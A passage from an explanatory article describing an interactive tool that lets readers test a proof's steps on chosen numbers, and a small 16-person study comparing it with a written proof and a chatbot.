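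One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. A reader moves a slider to choose x, and each step of the proof shows the resulting values. At x = 5, x² − 1 is 24, which factors as 4 × 6. At x = 2, it is 3, which is prime because its only factors are 1 and 3. The tool marks the steps that fail, so the reader can see why x must be greater than 2. Clicking on a claim also shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

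Kambhamettu and colleagues compared the tool with a written proof and a chatbot in a study with 16 participants. When participants used the tool, they answered questions about the proof more correctly and in more detail, and an instructor preferred their descriptions of the proof. A larger test would be worthwhile, because the study was small and relied on one instructor's preferences, and an earlier project that added visual links to proofs was popular with students but did not measurably improve their understanding.

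Running a theorem on examples could also help people check formal statements. With the faulty definition of "divides", the theorem about 24 would also hold at n = 3, where n³ − 4n is 15, and a reader would see that something was wrong. However, the current tool handles only algebraic theorems about numbers, and readers can't test a definition of property (T) by trying different numbers.
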